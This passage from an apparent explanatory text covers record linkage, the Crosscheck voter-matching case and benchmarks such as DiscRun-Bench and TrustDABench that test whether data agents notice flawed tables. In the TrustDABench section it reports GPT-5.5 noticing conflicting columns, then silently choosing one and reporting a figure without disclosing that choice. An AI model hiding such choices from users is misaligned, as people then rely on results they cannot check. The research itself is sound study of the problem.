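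Agents can create mismatched definitions even within a single database if they select the data for the same concept in different ways. In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a research system that sends out several agents to query a database in parallel and combines their findings in a report. They tested it on ACLED, a database of more than 1.6 million records of armed conflict and protest, which has four columns for the groups involved in an event. If one agent searches two of these columns for protesters and another searches all four, their totals will not be comparable.

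DataSTORM compares the agents' queries with one another and with earlier ones, and requests new queries where the filters don't match. To measure whether this helps, GPT-5 groups all the queries in a report that concern the same concept, such as "political violence". It then judges whether the queries in each group define that concept in the same way. It does this separately for six dimensions, such as place and time period:

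score = groups with consistent filters ÷ all groups of two or more queries

A dimension without any such groups gets a score of 1. The report's overall score is the average over the six dimensions. On ten topics, the results with and without the consistency check were:

| Dimension | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Population covered | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Type of event | 0.36 | 0.53 |
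| Groups involved | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| What the query counts | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Place | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Time period | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Overall** | **0.406** | **0.549** |

The check helped most in making queries cover the same population. Without it, for example, one query included only events in Sudan, while another for the same regional claim had no such restriction. Even with the check, queries were often inconsistent, especially in how they identified the groups involved.

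Checking each query separately would miss most of these problems. In a manual review of 50 numerical claims from DataSTORM's reports, 47 of the underlying queries correctly answered their questions, three were unclear and none was clearly wrong. One query can correctly count conflict events and another can correctly add up deaths, but a report that uses the two results interchangeably to show the scale of a conflict is misleading.

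The consistency scores come from only ten topics, and GPT-5 both ran the research and judged the queries, so it may have missed some of its own inconsistencies. A high score doesn't show that a definition is right, because every query could use the same wrong filter. Companies can enforce consistency with software that supplies a shared definition of each figure, but someone still has to choose a definition that suits the decision.

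## Linking records without a reliable shared key

Even if two tables define their columns the same way, an agent that combines them must still work out which rows describe the same person, company or product. A shared customer number makes this easy. Without one, the agent has to rely on record linkage, comparing details that may contain typing errors, change over time or belong to several people. This can produce false matches, which link the records of different people, and missed matches, which leave one person's records unlinked.

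### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969, building on work by Howard Newcombe and colleagues from 1959. According to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), it is still widely in use. Software compares each record in one file with each record in the other and notes which fields agree. Two probabilities determine how much an agreement is worth:

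- m is the probability that the field agrees if both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors.
- u is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence if the records describe different people.

The field then adds one of two weights to the pair's score:

weight for agreement = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight for disagreement = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

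For a surname with m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, this gives:

agreement = log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.01) ≈ +6.6

disagreement = log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −4.3

Agreement on the surname therefore multiplies the odds that the records describe the same person by 95, and disagreement divides them by about 20. For month of birth, m might be 0.97 and u is about 1 in 12, so the weights are +3.5 and −4.9. Agreement on the month is weaker evidence than agreement on the surname because many strangers share a birth month.

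The software adds up the weights of all fields. Suppose two files list the same 1,000 people. They form a million pairs of records, but only 1,000 of these pairs belong together. With the two fields above, the expected numbers are:

| Surname | Month of birth | Total weight | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | +10.1 | 922 | 832 |
| Agrees | Differs | +1.6 | 28 | 9,158 |
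| Differs | Agrees | −0.8 | 48 | 82,418 |
| Differs | Differs | −9.2 | 2 | 906,592 |

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among pairs that belong together and among pairs that don't, and real fields often aren't. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that American voters named June were often born in June, so agreement on both this first name and the birth month is weaker evidence of a match than the sum of the weights suggests.

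### Two thresholds

The software links all pairs that score above an upper threshold and rejects all pairs below a lower one. A person examines the pairs in between, in a step called clerical review. To set the thresholds, the user chooses the maximum share of pairs from different people that can be wrongly linked and the maximum share of pairs from the same person that can be wrongly rejected. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same limits leaves fewer pairs for review. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains this result in detail.

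Suppose the limits in the example are 0.1% for false matches and 5% for missed matches. The software can then link every pair that agrees on both fields and reject every pair with different surnames, which leaves 9,186 pairs for review. If the limit for missed matches is lowered to 1%, the software can reject only the pairs that differ on both fields, and reviewers have to examine more than 91,000 pairs.

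Although the software stays within the 0.1% limit, 832 of its 1,754 links are wrong. Pairs of records from different people outnumber pairs from the same person 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. If the software also compared a postcode for which m = 0.9 and u = 0.001, about 829 correct pairs and only one false pair would agree on all three fields. An agent that links large files by name and birth date alone should therefore expect many false matches, even when both fields agree exactly.

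Nobody knows m and u in advance. The software usually starts with a guess, estimates how likely each pair of records is to match, uses those estimates to update m and u, and repeats until the values settle. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the choice of thresholds as subjective, because users base it on manual review or on a comparison of results at different thresholds. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) points out that the right thresholds also change with each combination of missing fields.

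The original method also evaluates each pair of records separately, so it may link one record to several others. An agent that then joins the tables can count the same value several times, as in a fan trap. In 1989, Matthew Jaro addressed this by having the software choose the best overall set of one-to-one links.

### How false matches weaken a relationship

False matches often make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose an outcome y depends on x with slope β, and the two are in separate files. If a share λ of the links is correct and each of the rest attaches a random person's outcome, the expected outcome in the linked data is:

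E(y | x) = λ × (α + βx) + (1 − λ) × average y

Only the first part depends on x, so the slope in the linked data is λβ. With a true slope β of 0.5 and 90% correct links (λ = 0.9), that slope is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If each coupon a shop sends leads to 0.5 extra purchases and the shop breaks even at 0.48, an agent that used the linked data would estimate 0.45 and stop sending profitable coupons.

In 1965, John Neter, Scott Maynes and R. Ramanathan studied what happens when researchers check survey answers against official records and some of the records belong to the wrong people. They showed that even a small share of false matches could seriously distort the results. If every answer is correct but 10% of the links are false, up to 10% of people will seem to have given a wrong answer.

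If λ is known and the false matches really are random, the correction is simple: 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. In 1993, Fritz Scheuren and William Winkler proposed a more general correction that estimates the bias from the probability that each link is correct. Partha Lahiri and Michael Larsen improved on this in 2005 by replacing each person's x with the average x of everyone to whom the linked outcome might belong, weighted by probability. If an outcome has a 90% chance of belonging to someone with x = 10 and a 10% chance of belonging to someone with x = 20, the regression uses:

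0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

This gives an unbiased slope if the probabilities are right. Later researchers have also treated the true links as missing data, as in *Analysis of Linked Files*. For instance, software can generate several plausible sets of links, analyse each one and combine the results. The final margin of error then includes the uncertainty about the links, which an agent would ignore if it kept only the best link for each record.

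False matches are rarely completely random, because the software tends to confuse people with similar names or addresses. Neighbours often have similar incomes, for example, so linking a person to their neighbour may weaken a relationship with income less than the formula predicts. Dividing by λ would then make the slope too large.

### When errors fall on some groups more than others

If linkage errors are more common in one group, they can create a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose an agent links a list of patients to hospital records to find out how many were admitted last year, and treats anyone without a link as not admitted. In both of two equally large groups, the true share is 10%:

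| Linkage errors | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| The software misses 5% of A's admissions and 20% of B's | 9.5% | 8% |
| The software links 5% of B's other patients to a stranger's admission | 10% | 14.5% |

Missed matches make group B look healthier compared with group A, and false matches make it look sicker. If 12% of group B had been admitted, missing 20% of those admissions would lower the figure to 9.6%, almost the same as group A's. An agent that assigned nurses based on these figures could send too few to either group.

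One cause of unequal errors is that names can appear in different alphabets. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. In 3.83% of the pairs, one name is in the Latin alphabet and the other is in a different script, such as Cyrillic or Arabic. Software that can't convert between scripts would fail on these pairs. That would have little effect on its overall accuracy, but the errors would fall almost entirely on people and companies with names in other scripts. An agent should therefore measure linkage errors separately for each group it compares.

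### Crosscheck and US voter lists

The Interstate Crosscheck Program gave US states lists of possible duplicate voter registrations, which the states could use to cancel registrations. Participating states shared their voter files, and the programme flagged every registration that matched one from another state on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012, it processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

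The lists also included the last four digits of each voter's Social Security number, if the state had them. Crosscheck's guide recommended cancelling the registration with the earlier date if these digits matched and the middle names were consistent. An Indiana law went further by requiring local officials to cancel an Indiana registration if it had the earlier date and the name and date of birth matched. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against that law.

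A matching name and date of birth may seem conclusive, but in a large country many people share both. Goel and colleagues estimated how many matches to expect by chance. If n voters have the same name and birth year, and p is the probability that two of them share a birthday, the estimated number of people who voted twice is:

double voters = (matching pairs − p × n(n − 1) ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose 200 voters share a name and birth year. They form 19,900 pairs. If p, the probability that two of them share a birthday, is 1 in 365, about 55 pairs should do so by chance. If the voter file has 60 pairs that do, the estimate is only about five double voters.

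Goel and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to 104 million votes from the 2012 presidential election. They adjusted p for the popularity of names at different times of year and for the lower number of births at weekends. They found 763,133 pairs with the same name and date of birth, but estimated that about 97% of the pairs were two different people and that 21,724 were double votes. An older method that didn't fully account for the changing popularity of names gave an estimate of about 200,000 double votes from the same data.

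Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate was about one double vote for every 4,000 voters, but the true rate may be much lower. One North Carolina politician seemed to have voted in two states because the politician's mother had signed next to the politician's old registration in South Carolina. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of registrations as having voted, those errors would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. A check of poll books in Philadelphia found an error rate of about 1%.

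To estimate what cancelling registrations would do, Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. Both sets of social security digits were available for 34,900 pairs:

| Which registration someone used to vote | Same digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
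| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| **Total** | **25,987** | **8,913** |

About a quarter of these pairs had different digits, so they were almost certainly false matches. Even where the digits matched, cancelling the registration with the earlier date would have prevented seven double votes and put 2,542 apparently legitimate votes at risk. Goel and colleagues summarise this as more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for every double vote prevented. In 2014, the ratio was lower, at about 224 to one (2,018 to 9).

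The ratio gets worse if officials ignore the digits. Cancelling the earlier registration in all 34,900 pairs would also have affected the 1,678 people in the second column who voted with that registration, and up to 1,476 more from pairs in which two different people voted. In total, it would have affected up to 5,696 legitimate votes, or about 800 for every double vote prevented. In 65% of the pairs, officials could not compare the digits because at least one registration lacked them.

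These figures come from one state and from pairs with known digits, which may not be typical. But even if double votes were ten times as common, cancelling the earlier registration in pairs with matching digits would put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote. Some of the affected voters might be able to register again in time, so fewer votes would probably be lost.

### Language models as record matchers

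Language models can judge whether two records belong together without anyone estimating m and u, because they can interpret abbreviations, aliases and conflicting details. Researchers usually measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of links that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the sanctions data, Smith and colleagues compared several models with the rule-based program that OpenSanctions, which maintains the data, had used. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 99.0%, and a small model that can run on a company's own computers reached 98.2%. The rule-based program reached 91.3%. It found 99.4% of the true matches, but about 15% of its links were wrong.

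Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons had the same name and country but different identity numbers and fathers, yet the older program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. The language models instead performed worst on names in different scripts, so their errors may also affect some groups more than others.

The scores partly reflect the makeup of the test. About 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0%. A third of the pairs were secondary records, such as a politician's terms in office, which the database had merged automatically and which were always matches.

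An agent that screens bank customers would see a much smaller share of true matches than the test had. The small model's results imply that it wrongly linked about 4.6% of the pairs that didn't belong together. If only 100 out of 10,000 pairs were true matches and the rest were as hard as those in the test, the model would find about 98 of the true matches but also produce around 460 false ones, so more than four in five of its links would be wrong. Most pairs in real screening are easier to reject, so the share of wrong links would probably be lower, but an agent shouldn't freeze accounts based on such links alone.

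Whether a language model is worth using also depends on how tidy the records are. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares EnsembleLink, which uses language models, with fastLink and Splink, two popular programs based on the Fellegi–Sunter model. The F1 scores were:

| Records | EnsembleLink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters, some with new addresses | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
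| The same, with 20% of people in only one file | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Records from five domains | 86.0% | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Harder versions of these records | 83.2% | 64.8% | 66.3% |

The three programs performed nearly equally on the voter records, which have consistent fields. On the hardest records, EnsembleLink led by about 17 percentage points. An agent could therefore run one of the older programs on files with consistent fields and use the language model only for difficult pairs.

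### Data Agent Bench

In these tests, the programs knew that their task was to match records. In Data Agent Bench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, an agent has to discover this for itself while it answers a larger question. The first version, from March 2026, had 54 questions over 12 datasets, about half the number of questions in the current one. Ma and colleagues took public data, spread each dataset over at least two database systems and changed it to resemble what they had seen in companies. Of the 54 questions, 26 involved keys that didn't match as written:

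- In the data on books and on local businesses, identifiers had different prefixes, like the bid_123 and bref_123 mentioned earlier.
- In the customer data, they added spaces to the end of a quarter of the identifiers.
- In the stock data, one table had full names such as "Tokyo Stock Exchange" and another had index symbols such as "N225".

The extra spaces may be more dangerous than the prefixes, because the prefixes leave the join empty, which an agent is likely to notice. If a quarter of the identifiers in one table have an extra space, a join that treats the space as part of the identifier loses a quarter of the matches but still returns a normal-looking table. If both tables have this problem independently, the join can lose up to 44% of the matches, because only 56% of the pairs (0.75 × 0.75) have no extra spaces.

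Ma and colleagues tested five models, giving each 50 attempts per question. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 38% of its attempts correct, followed by GPT-5-mini at 30%. Across all 50 attempts, the best agent found the right answer at least once for no more than 69% of the questions. The grading was lenient, because an answer passed if it contained the right value, even alongside wrong ones.

Inconsistent spellings were a bigger obstacle than prefixes. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of the questions about books correctly but only 32% of those about music, where the agent had to match differently spelled entries for the same song. Claude Opus 4.6, tested with the same basic tools, scored 100% on books and 7% on music. An agent can remove a prefix with one rule, but matching misspelled songs requires a separate judgement for each pair. This comparison is rough because each dataset had only three questions,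 and the questions differ in other ways too.

GPT-5 sorted 1,147 of the wrong answers by their main cause. In 45% of them the agent had carried out a sound plan incorrectly, in 40% the plan itself was wrong, and in 15% the agent had chosen the wrong data. Many of the implementation errors came from simple text searches, such as one for "MALE" in patients' descriptions that also matched every "FEMALE". *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk in which Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators, said that agents often stuck to their first plan even after the data contradicted it. An agent that had planned an ordinary join might therefore go ahead with it even after seeing extra spaces in some identifiers.

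Scores have risen quickly since then. In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) report 94.67% on the same 54 questions, which put their system first among 40 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. The system uses Claude Opus 5 and a separate model that learns which columns play the same role, such as "buyer_id" in one department's data and "customer_id" in another's. The agent receives these column matches before it starts but still has to check which records belong to the same customer.

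Without the separate model, their agent scored 84.13%. A stronger language model and better tools therefore seem to explain most of the progress since March. The separate model helped on five datasets, which did not include the music data, so its benefit probably came from finding and interpreting the right columns rather than from linking misspelled records. The full system also cost more, about $83 instead of $56 for one run through all the questions.

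### When the link is right but the records still don't match

A correct link shows only that two records describe the same person. Robodebt could link the right person's tax and benefit records and still produce a false debt, because the tax record covered a year and the benefit record covered a fortnight.

Crosscheck's rule for choosing which registration to cancel relied on the registration date, which states define differently. Some record when a person first registered, and others record when someone last changed the entry. Suppose a voter registers in state A in 2012, moves to state B and registers there in 2014, and returns to state A in 2016. If state A reactivates the old registration and keeps its 2012 date, the voter's current registration will look older than the abandoned one in state B. An agent that followed the rule would correctly match both registrations to the same person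 but cancel the current one.

The Iowa data had 11,972 pairs with matching digits in which the person had voted with only one registration. In at least 21% of them, that was the registration with the earlier date. The date was therefore a poor guide to which registration the person used, and differing definitions of the date were only part of the reason. An agent could instead ask both states when the person last voted, although clerks sometimes record a vote next to the wrong name.

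## Whether agents notice problems nobody has pointed out

Noticing a problem and handling it are separate abilities. An agent that knows a registration date is unreliable can look for a better one, but it first has to suspect the date. In the bottle order, the agent first has to realise that the supplier's 80 might not mean bottles. Once it knows that the figure means 80 cases of 12 per month, it still has to convert that correctly to 240 bottles a week.

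A wrong order alone doesn't show whether the agent overlooked a problem or noticed it and handled it badly. Most of the 580 failed runs that Yan and colleagues audited ended in a normal-looking wrong result, which either failure can produce. An agent needs a reason to look for problems if it overlooks them, and a better method or more information if it notices them but handles them badly.

### The RADAR benchmark

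*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models answer questions about flawed tables. (Yan and colleagues later gave the same name to an unrelated system.) Experts collected 27 public tables and wrote 53 tasks about them. They also wrote 260 small programs that each damage a table in one of five ways that affect the answer. A table of taxi rides, for example, might lack some distances, contain fares of −1, list a $10,000 fare for a short ride, mix formats or units, or include a ride that ended before it began. Each program changes at most 10% of the rows and produces a repaired table, from which the benchmark computes the correct answer.

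Three of the nine models, working with Python, answered this share of the questions correctly:

| Error in the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| Extreme values | 83% | 65% | 60% |
| Mixed formats or units | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Placeholders such as −1 | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Missing values | 51% | 74% | 38% |
| Contradictions between cells | 41% | 45% | 30% |

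All three models are now old. The prompt told them to watch for all five kinds of error, though not where to find them, and agents often get no such warning. Even with that warning, o4-mini's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when cells contradicted one another.

Some of these failures came from how the models handled the problem. Gu and colleagues observed that models with Python often applied a standard routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. o4-mini answered 68% of questions correctly when dropping the row was the right response, but only 45% when it had to derive the right value from other cells, such as calculating a missing body mass index from height and weight.

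### Telling a model where the errors are

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, used RADAR's tables to separate the two abilities. For 154 of the tasks, reviewers listed every wrong cell that could affect the answer and decided how to fix it. Three newer models, Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini, then answered each question from three versions of the table:

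- the flawed original
- a copy with every relevant error marked, and an instruction to correct the marked values or exclude their rows
- a copy that the reviewers had already repaired.

Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly, and the changes were too uncertain to show a benefit. With Python, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Since no model can score above 100%, all three must have got at least 39% of the questions wrong even with every error pointed out. The markers may have caused some of this gap by turning numbers into text that the models' code had to process. But the gap is so large that noticing the errors was probably not the only obstacle.

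Knowing what to do about a problem helps an agent much more than knowing where it is. In *PrepBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 306 data-preparation tasks whose original instructions were often ambiguous. For instance, a request might ask for average registration fees without explaining how to treat someone who appears twice. The best model, GPT-5.1-Codex, completed 54.9% of the tasks correctly, and 85.3% when the instructions specified how to handle every such case.

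Noticing is also unreliable in its own right. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to list all rows with relevant errors, and moved the same rows to different places in the table. The order of the rows made no difference to the correct answer, but it did affect how often the models found every bad row:

| Model, without Python | Bad rows near the top | Bad rows near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
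| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

The models were also less likely to find all the bad rows when those rows were far apart. When the models used Python, position had a smaller effect in the same direction. An agent can partly compensate by inspecting several shuffled copies of a table. Zhang and colleagues combined five such inspections with instructions for checking and fixing what they found, and five models' accuracy on RADAR's 313 medium-sized tables rose by 3.8 to 18.5 points.

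In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find values that didn't belong, such as a German phone prefix for a customer in another country. The models found a smaller share of the errors when tables were larger or contained more errors, even though finding errors was their only task.

### DiscRun-Bench

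People ordinarily ask an agent for a figure or a file, not a list of errors. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, built DiscRun-Bench to test whether agents report problems in such work. Its ten families of data-preparation tasks cover subjects such as river flow, climate, business loans and online retail. Each family has hidden problems in its data, and its variants differ in how much the prompt reveals about them. Ten of the 33 variants, one per family, give no hint. The other 23 point towards a problem or tell the agent how to respond to one.

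Chen and Arifuzzaman also varied how much other information the agent gets. At the lowest level, it gets only the raw files and an instruction to clean and prepare them for analysis. At the middle level, it gets a specific task, and at the highest level it also gets documentation, such as format descriptions and lists of codes.

One family uses a file of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Each row has a date and one cell listing all the companies' ticker symbols, separated by commas. An agent that expects one company per cell might read only the first symbol and produce a normal-looking table of monthly returns for one company instead of the whole index.

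The benchmark scores two things separately. A program compares the agent's data with the correct values, and a keyword search checks whether the agent's written answer mentions the problem. A run passes only if the data are correct and the required caveats are there. An agent that gets the values right but gives no caveat earns only a partial result, as does one that gives the caveat but gets the values wrong. The caveat score for problems that the prompt didn't name is:

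noticing rate = unnamed problems reported ÷ all unnamed problems in the data

When the prompt hints at the problem, the benchmark instead measures the share of required caveats that the agent gives. Over three runs of each task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 57% of the problems that the prompt did not name and gave 76% of the required caveats when it had a hint. It therefore omitted 24% of these caveats even though the prompt had pointed to the problem.

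Hints had less effect on how often the agents passed. In one run of each variant with a specific task and no documentation, the results were:

| Model | Passed without a hint | Passed with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 10 | 57% of 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 | 9% of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 of 10 | 0% of 23 |

The hints did sometimes reduce the number of steps. On the business loans, Sonnet took 19 steps without a hint and got a partial result, but passed two hinted variants in 11 and 16 steps. The two weakest models mostly failed to submit a valid answer, so we can tell little from their results about what they noticed.

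Documentation helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Sonnet passed a task that involved merging country statistics from two sources when it had no documentation, but ran out of steps when it had it. GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation of Chicago's food inspections in its explanation, but its code did something else.

How often the models missed a problem depended heavily on the kind of problem. Sonnet missed none of 19 unit problems and Haiku missed one of 19. But when the documentation disagreed with the file's format, Sonnet missed the problem in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in 18 of 18.

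This contrast rests on very little data. Of the ten task families, only the climate family has a unit problem listed among its main traps, and only the river-flow family has a conflict with the documentation listed. Each count therefore seems to come from repeated runs on one dataset. Many runs also gave the agent no documentation, so it may have had no way to see the conflict. The result justifies testing more such conflicts, but it doesn't establish that agents miss 95% of them.

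### Whether agents only need to be asked

Chen and Arifuzzaman argue that agents miss many problems because nothing in their routine asks about them, rather than because they can't detect them. To test this, they placed Haiku in a scaffold, a fixed sequence of steps around the model:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task and notes the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
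2. **Run.** The agent does the work as before, with the plan added to its instructions. It may depart from the plan if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify.** The model reviews the answer, and ordinary software checks the format of the files.
4. **Resolve.** If the review fails, the agent tries again with corrections or refers the task to a person.

The scaffold contains no information about the hidden problems in a particular task. It raised Haiku above the larger Sonnet, which worked without it:

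| Agent | Mean task score | Share of caveats given |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Haiku with the scaffold | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.85 |

If the same model reports more problems after writing a plan, it must already have been able to detect at least some of them. Planning contributed about 0.10 of the rise in the task score, and the second attempts contributed only about 0.01.

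Much of the remaining gain came from accepting misformatted answers rather than from noticing problems. In 22 of 147 runs without the scaffold, Haiku put an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting, and the software rejected it. The scaffold's software accepts such answers, which added about 0.09 to the task score. When Chen and Arifuzzaman applied the same leniency to the old answers, they estimated that this change alone would explain between 14% and 71% of the gain. The range is wide because they no longer had most of the rejected answers.

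They couldn't repeat this calculation for the caveats, so formatting may also explain part of the rise in the caveat rate from 0.74 to 0.90. About 15% of Haiku's runs had the formatting fault, so if the scorer found no caveats in the rejected answers, the repair could account for nearly all of the 16-point increase. The scaffold also raised the caveat rate by about 17 points both with and without hints. If it worked mainly by prompting the agent to look for hidden problems, it should help more without hints, whereas repaired formatting would help in both cases.

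Keyword scoring adds further doubt, because an agent can get credit for mentioning "coverage" without understanding what is missing, and can get none for a caveat in unexpected wording. The scaffold's own prompts share some vocabulary with a few of the tasks, but the rise was still at least 12.5 points without those tasks. The scaffold brought no gain for GPT-4o-mini, which ran out of room for the data it had read, or for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which didn't follow the plan.

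Better evidence that asking helps comes from Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, who gave models the same flawed tables with and without a warning that tables might be distorted. They made 50 small tables that a person should be able to repair easily. In one, the headings for volume and weight had swapped units, so a parcel had a "volume" of 21.5 kilograms. In another, a column of city populations had moved up by one row, so each city had the next one's population. With Python and the table in the prompt, OpenAI's models got these results, counting a question as correct if any of three attempts was right:

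| Model | Original tables | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 78% | 80% |

The warning clearly helped the two older models. In a timesheet where some rows had moved one column to the right, GPT-5 counted employees with overtime from the wrong values. After the warning, it wrote code to move the rows back before counting. GPT-5.2 gained only one more correct answer out of 50, because it already handled most of the flaws it could handle. Every model solved fewer than half of the tables in which a column had moved up or down. GPT-5.2 solved three of these 11 tables without the warning and no more with it.

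Chen and Arifuzzaman are therefore probably right that asking agents to look for problems helps, but their experiment can't show how much. The models tested in RADAR were warned from the start and still failed often. An agent's instructions should mention possible mismatches, since this takes almost no effort, but whoever writes them shouldn't expect the agent to find every one.

### TrustDABench

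Some problems cannot be repaired, and the agent should stop. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) created the 2,340 tasks in *TrustDABench* by taking questions that an agent could answer from spreadsheets or similar files, then altering the files. In 1,205 tasks, the files no longer support a single answer, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In the other 1,135, the data look different but the answer is unchanged.

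For the unanswerable tasks, another language model judged the responses. A full refusal has to give the right reason and no concrete answer. A partial refusal recognises the problem but answers anyway, for example with a guess. The score is:

refusal score = (full refusals + 0.5 × partial refusals) ÷ unanswerable tasks

Averaged over the two collections of questions, the eight models scored:

| Model | Refusal score |
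|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% |

Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the tasks. Telling the models about the possible alterations raised scores, especially for stronger models, but scores remained low.

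Shi and colleagues made the tasks unanswerable in seven ways:

| Alteration | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Removing a necessary column | 396 |
| Removing necessary values | 282 |
| Giving two different columns the same heading | 208 |
| Adding a conflicting value for the same fact | 148 |
| Removing data needed only in a later step | 121 |
| Removing a necessary file | 32 |
| Removing labels that locate the data, such as sheet names | 18 |

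Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.49% when something was missing and 0.46% when headings or values conflicted. The 356 tasks with a conflict gave the models 2,848 chances to refuse, and their scores added up to the equivalent of about 13 full refusals. No model scored above 2.16% on either kind of conflict. A missing column often interrupts the agent's code, but when two columns have the same heading, the agent can still compute with either one.

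In one of the header conflicts, an agent noticed the problem and still delivered a silent error. A company's file had one column for each employee's total performance score and another for a partial score, and Shi and colleagues gave both the heading "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. The Python library it used had added ".1" to the second heading, and GPT-5.5 took the column without this suffix to be the real total. It reported that 58.48% of employees were high performers and didn't mention that it had chosen between two columns. The other column would have given 69.79%.

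Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake with a file of range hoods that listed the same batch twice, once with 43 units and once with 25. Sonnet counted both entries and reported a total of 1,176, but the correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which entry was right.

Shi and colleagues merged ten sheets of a personnel file, named January to October, which removed the only record of the month. The question asked which shop had the oldest staff each month. GPT-5.5 looked for a month, didn't find one, and grouped the employees by the month they were hired. Its table ran from July 2017 to October 2025 and didn't answer the question.

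The refusal score thus depends both on whether an agent notices a problem and on whether it is willing to stop. In one of the two collections, Shi and colleagues classed about 75% of the responses without a valid refusal as silent answers, which showed no sign of the problem. GPT-5.5's handling of the two total scores suggests that some agents had noticed the problem while they worked. An agent that recorded such problems as it found them could at least report them to the user.

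The score also covers only unanswerable tasks, so it doesn't penalise an agent for refusing a question it could have answered. The 1,135 answerable tasks partly make up for this. On these, Shi and colleagues measured how often a model failed on an altered file after it had answered the original question correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 failed least often, at 9.10%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B failed most often, at 36.99%.

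For every model, the most damaging change was adding rows that weren't real observations, such as totals or test entries, even though each had a label identifying it. Total rows create a mismatch in the level of detail, and an agent that adds one to the rows it summarises counts those rows twice.

The answerable tasks also include 15 that involve unit conversion. In these, a column might change from kilograms to grams, and its label changes to match. They therefore test whether an agent reads a correct label and converts the values, not whether it notices a missing or wrong label. Fifteen cases are too few to rank the models on unit conversion.

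### Why the results differ so much

Sonnet 4.6 passed 70% of the hinted tasks in DiscRun-Bench, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored under 14% for refusals in TrustDABench. Much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks define success. An agent can pass a DiscRun-Bench task by solving it and adding a caveat, but an answer with a caveat earns at most half a point on TrustDABench's unanswerable tasks. Someone who needs a rough figure might prefer the answer with the caveat, but an agent about to place an order should stop.

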